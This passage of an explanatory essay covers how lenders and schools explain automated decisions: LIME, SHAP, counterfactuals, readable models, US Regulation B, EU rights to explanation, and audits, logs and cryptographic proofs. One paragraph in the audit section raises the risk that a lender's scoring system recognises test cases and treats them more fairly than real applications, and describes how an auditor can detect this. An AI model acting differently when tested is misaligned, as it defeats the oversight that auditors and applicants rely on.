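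LIME fits a new line for every applicant, which its defenders can offer as a reply, but Babic and Cohen object that the school would then be giving different applicants incompatible formulas. In their example, each of two rejected students gets a line that accounts for her own rejection but under which the other would have been admitted. They compare this to a court clerk who notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. Without knowing how the judge decided, the clerk tells a prisoner who didn't get parole that the missing diploma was the reason.

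The comparison somewhat understates what LIME can do. The clerk has seen one morning's decisions, whereas LIME can query the model about thousands of similar cases, so its formula may predict the effect of small changes well. Anyone with access to the model can also measure how far from the applicant's case the formula stays accurate, but the applicant can't. If she disputes the feature scores, she is disputing an imitation of the model rather than the model itself. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes this objection to both LIME and SHAP.

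Counterfactuals avoid that problem because they are claims about the model, and a new application could test them. But they are poor at exposing mistakes in the data, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues. Suppose our applicant owes only $3,000 and a clerk typed 30 instead of 3. Her true score is 80 − 3 = 77, which is above 60. The letter correctly tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of $45,000, so she looks for a better-paid job instead of asking the bank to correct its records.

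A list of the data the bank used would help her more. Within its formal account of contesting decisions, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proves that a person has grounds for a challenge if she can show that an input was wrong and that correcting it would reverse the decision. The paper recommends telling people which personal information went into a decision, and discusses letting them query the model about a limited set of changes to their own case.

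### Does it have to be the real reason?

According to Babic and Cohen, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that people who ask for a reason want to know whether the decision was justified under the rules of their community. A bank that can't tell what led its model to refuse an applicant may still point out that the applicant's income is low or work experience short, provided this is true and a legitimate ground for refusal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes the usual explanation methods as inadequate and so makes a related case for "justifiable AI", which would supply a legal rationale or supporting evidence for a credit decision.

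Babic and Cohen reply that people need the real reason in order to know what to expect. If a pilot slows down because of thick cloud but blames the gap between two planes, the pilot behind won't be ready the next time they meet thick cloud, and the planes may collide.

A legitimate reason can also hide an illegitimate one. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never cites it for white defendants. Each sentence looks justified until someone compares it with the others. Courts tolerate this risk with human judges, but Babic and Cohen see no need to tolerate it in a model, since people can build models whose actual rule they can read.

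Hadfield's standard may be enough for an applicant who only wants to know whether the refusal was defensible, but not for one who acts on the reason she is given. If the lender in our example gave her short work history as the reason, she might wait two years, apply again and be refused again, because the rule uses only income and debt. Zerilli's standard for justifying decisions would exclude such a reason because the reason doesn't predict what the model will do.

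### Models simple enough to read

One way to avoid explanations fitted afterwards is to use a model that people can read directly. Babic and Cohen give an example in which the law school admits everyone for whom

LSAT/100 + GPA/2 > 3.5

An applicant with a perfect 4.0 GPA can work out that she needs an LSAT score above 150. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions should rely on models people can read instead of black boxes that come with explanations.

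A readable model doesn't settle which input to blame, since the methods gave different answers even for the loan rule's very simple formula. But an applicant who has the formula can calculate every row of the table herself, so she doesn't depend on the bank's choice of method. She may still need accurate help with the calculation, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of refusals can fail even when the rules are fully readable.

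Readable models have limitations. Few people could apply a formula with 10,000 inputs, and in the law school example the simpler rule made 9 mistakes instead of 6. Babic and Cohen therefore oppose requiring readable models everywhere, but tentatively support banning opaque ones in some cases that involve democratic freedoms or fair procedure. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this with an explainer who had something to hide.

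### Credit refusals in the United States

American law on credit comes closest to requiring the real reason. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. As JD Supra reported, it isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

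The commentary also gives lenders some freedom. They need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. They may compare the applicant with everyone who applied or with people at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The SHAP rows of the table use these two comparison groups, so the lender could list debt as the main reason or omit it and comply with the commentary either way.

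The duty to give reasons still applied in December 2026, although the government had withdrawn some of its guidance. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) rejected the excuse that an algorithm was too complex to explain. A second CFPB circular (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from the agency's sample checklist if they didn't match the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the statutory duty remained, and the official commentary still requires accuracy.

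A further change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The duty to give reasons is not among the three main changes Cooley lists. An applicant is still entitled to learn that her district counted against her, but she can no longer use the effects test under Regulation B to argue that scoring by district is discriminatory.

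Enforcement is also in dispute. In November 2026, the campaign group Better Markets criticised AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. The group said the guidance ignored the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

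Colorado will go further than federal law from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan and let them correct mistakes. If someone mistyped an applicant's debt, she could then find the error herself.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low for the contract. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice what that phrase meant.

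The court ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

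The words "actually applied" rule out an invented reason, but the judgment doesn't give CK a way to check whether the reason she receives is invented. A regulator or court that obtains the confidential information is better placed to check.

This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A revised directive on consumer credit, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, covers more cases because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. Under the directive, borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review of the decision.

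Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that significantly affect people and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The wording of this right doesn't require the explanation to pass any particular test of accuracy.

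It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. The postponement doesn't clearly cover Article 86, which is among the Act's remedies and separate from those duties. But since the right applies only to high-risk systems, a bank could argue that nobody can rely on it before the rules for those systems take effect. Until someone settles this question, a refused borrower has a stronger case under the GDPR and the credit directive.

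### What an outsider can test

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the American standards agency NIST, proposed "explanation accuracy", which means that an explanation correctly reflects the reason for an output or the process that produced it. These laws mostly leave this unmeasured. The report's term is close to faithfulness, and the report distinguishes it from whether people can understand the explanation and whether the decision is right.

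Phillips and colleagues allowed a short explanation for a lay reader to leave out details that an expert would need. They did not set a minimum level of explanation accuracy, and noted that researchers were still developing ways to measure it.

How much of it an outsider can measure depends on what she has access to.

| Access | What an outsider can test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| One decision and its stated reason | Whether the personal data are correct, and whether the reason is a lawful one | Whether the reason affected the decision |
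| Repeated queries | Whether the stated change reverses the decision, whether changing only a person's sex or religion does, and how approval rates differ between groups | Behaviour in cases nobody tried, and whether the bank used this model for real decisions |
| The model itself | Which inputs it uses, what feature scores other methods and reference groups would give, and what its internal parts do | Why it learned its rule, and whether the bank used this version on the day |
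| Training records | Whether past decisions in the data were biased and, with the means to retrain, whether different data would have produced a different rule | What the designers privately wanted, and which rule the model learned, unless the tester also has the model |

People who have each received only one decision can learn more by comparing their decisions. If two applicants had the same income and debts but only one got a loan, the explanation "your debts were too high" is at best incomplete.

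Repeated queries are most useful to someone who doubts a stated reason. In our example, an examiner who could see only approvals and refusals would find that a person earning 40 can owe at most 20, and that a person earning 45 can owe at most 30. If she knew that the rule was a straight line, she could work out from these two results, without the bank's explanation, that each extra thousand of income allows two thousand more of debt. Bordt and colleagues argue on similar grounds that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly with cases she chooses.

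That is sound advice for an examiner looking for discrimination. But explanations can still be useful to the applicant, who has no such access and wants to know what to do next. An examiner may also get ideas about what to test from an explanation, particularly when a model has hundreds of inputs and she can't try every combination.

Letting applicants run a few queries themselves would narrow the gap, but lenders have reasons to object. Martens and colleagues point out that even one counterfactual can reveal a bank's confidential income threshold. With unlimited queries, applicants could also find out which false statements would get them a loan.

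### Logs, audits and cryptographic proofs

Lenders update their models, so an examiner who tests one in June may not be testing the version used to refuse someone in March. A log solves this if it records the inputs, the model version, the result and the reasons in the letter. The examiner can then run the stored version on the stored inputs. If the result differs, something in the record is wrong. For a language model, the log should also include the full prompt and the settings that control randomness, and the examiner may have to run the case many times.

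A lender could alter its log after a complaint. To show that it hasn't, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each day, a short string of characters that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would almost certainly change if anyone altered an entry. This check would not detect a false entry made at the time of the decision.

In an audit, someone chooses the tests independently of the lender. The test cases need to be realistic, because a lender that could recognise them might treat them more fairly than real applications. To detect this, the auditor can rerun a random sample of logged applications with one fact changed and compare the results with the original decisions.

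Cryptographic proofs can help when the lender won't show anyone its model. The lender publishes a fingerprint of the model and, for each decision, produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. The proof could show that the model with this fingerprint produced this refusal from these inputs, and that SHAP produced these feature scores with these settings and this reference group. The lender could then no longer make up the scores or secretly use a different model for some customers. Such proofs take far more computation than the decision itself, so they are more practical for small scoring models than for large language models.

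A proof of this kind doesn't show that the inputs were true, that the model was fair, or that the lender chose its explanation method honestly. In our example, the lender could prove that income lowered the applicant's score by 10 points and debt lowered it by 20, or that income lowered it by 20 and debt raised it by 10. To stop the lender from picking whichever explanation suits it in each case, a regulator would have to make it commit to one method and one reference group before it sees the applications.
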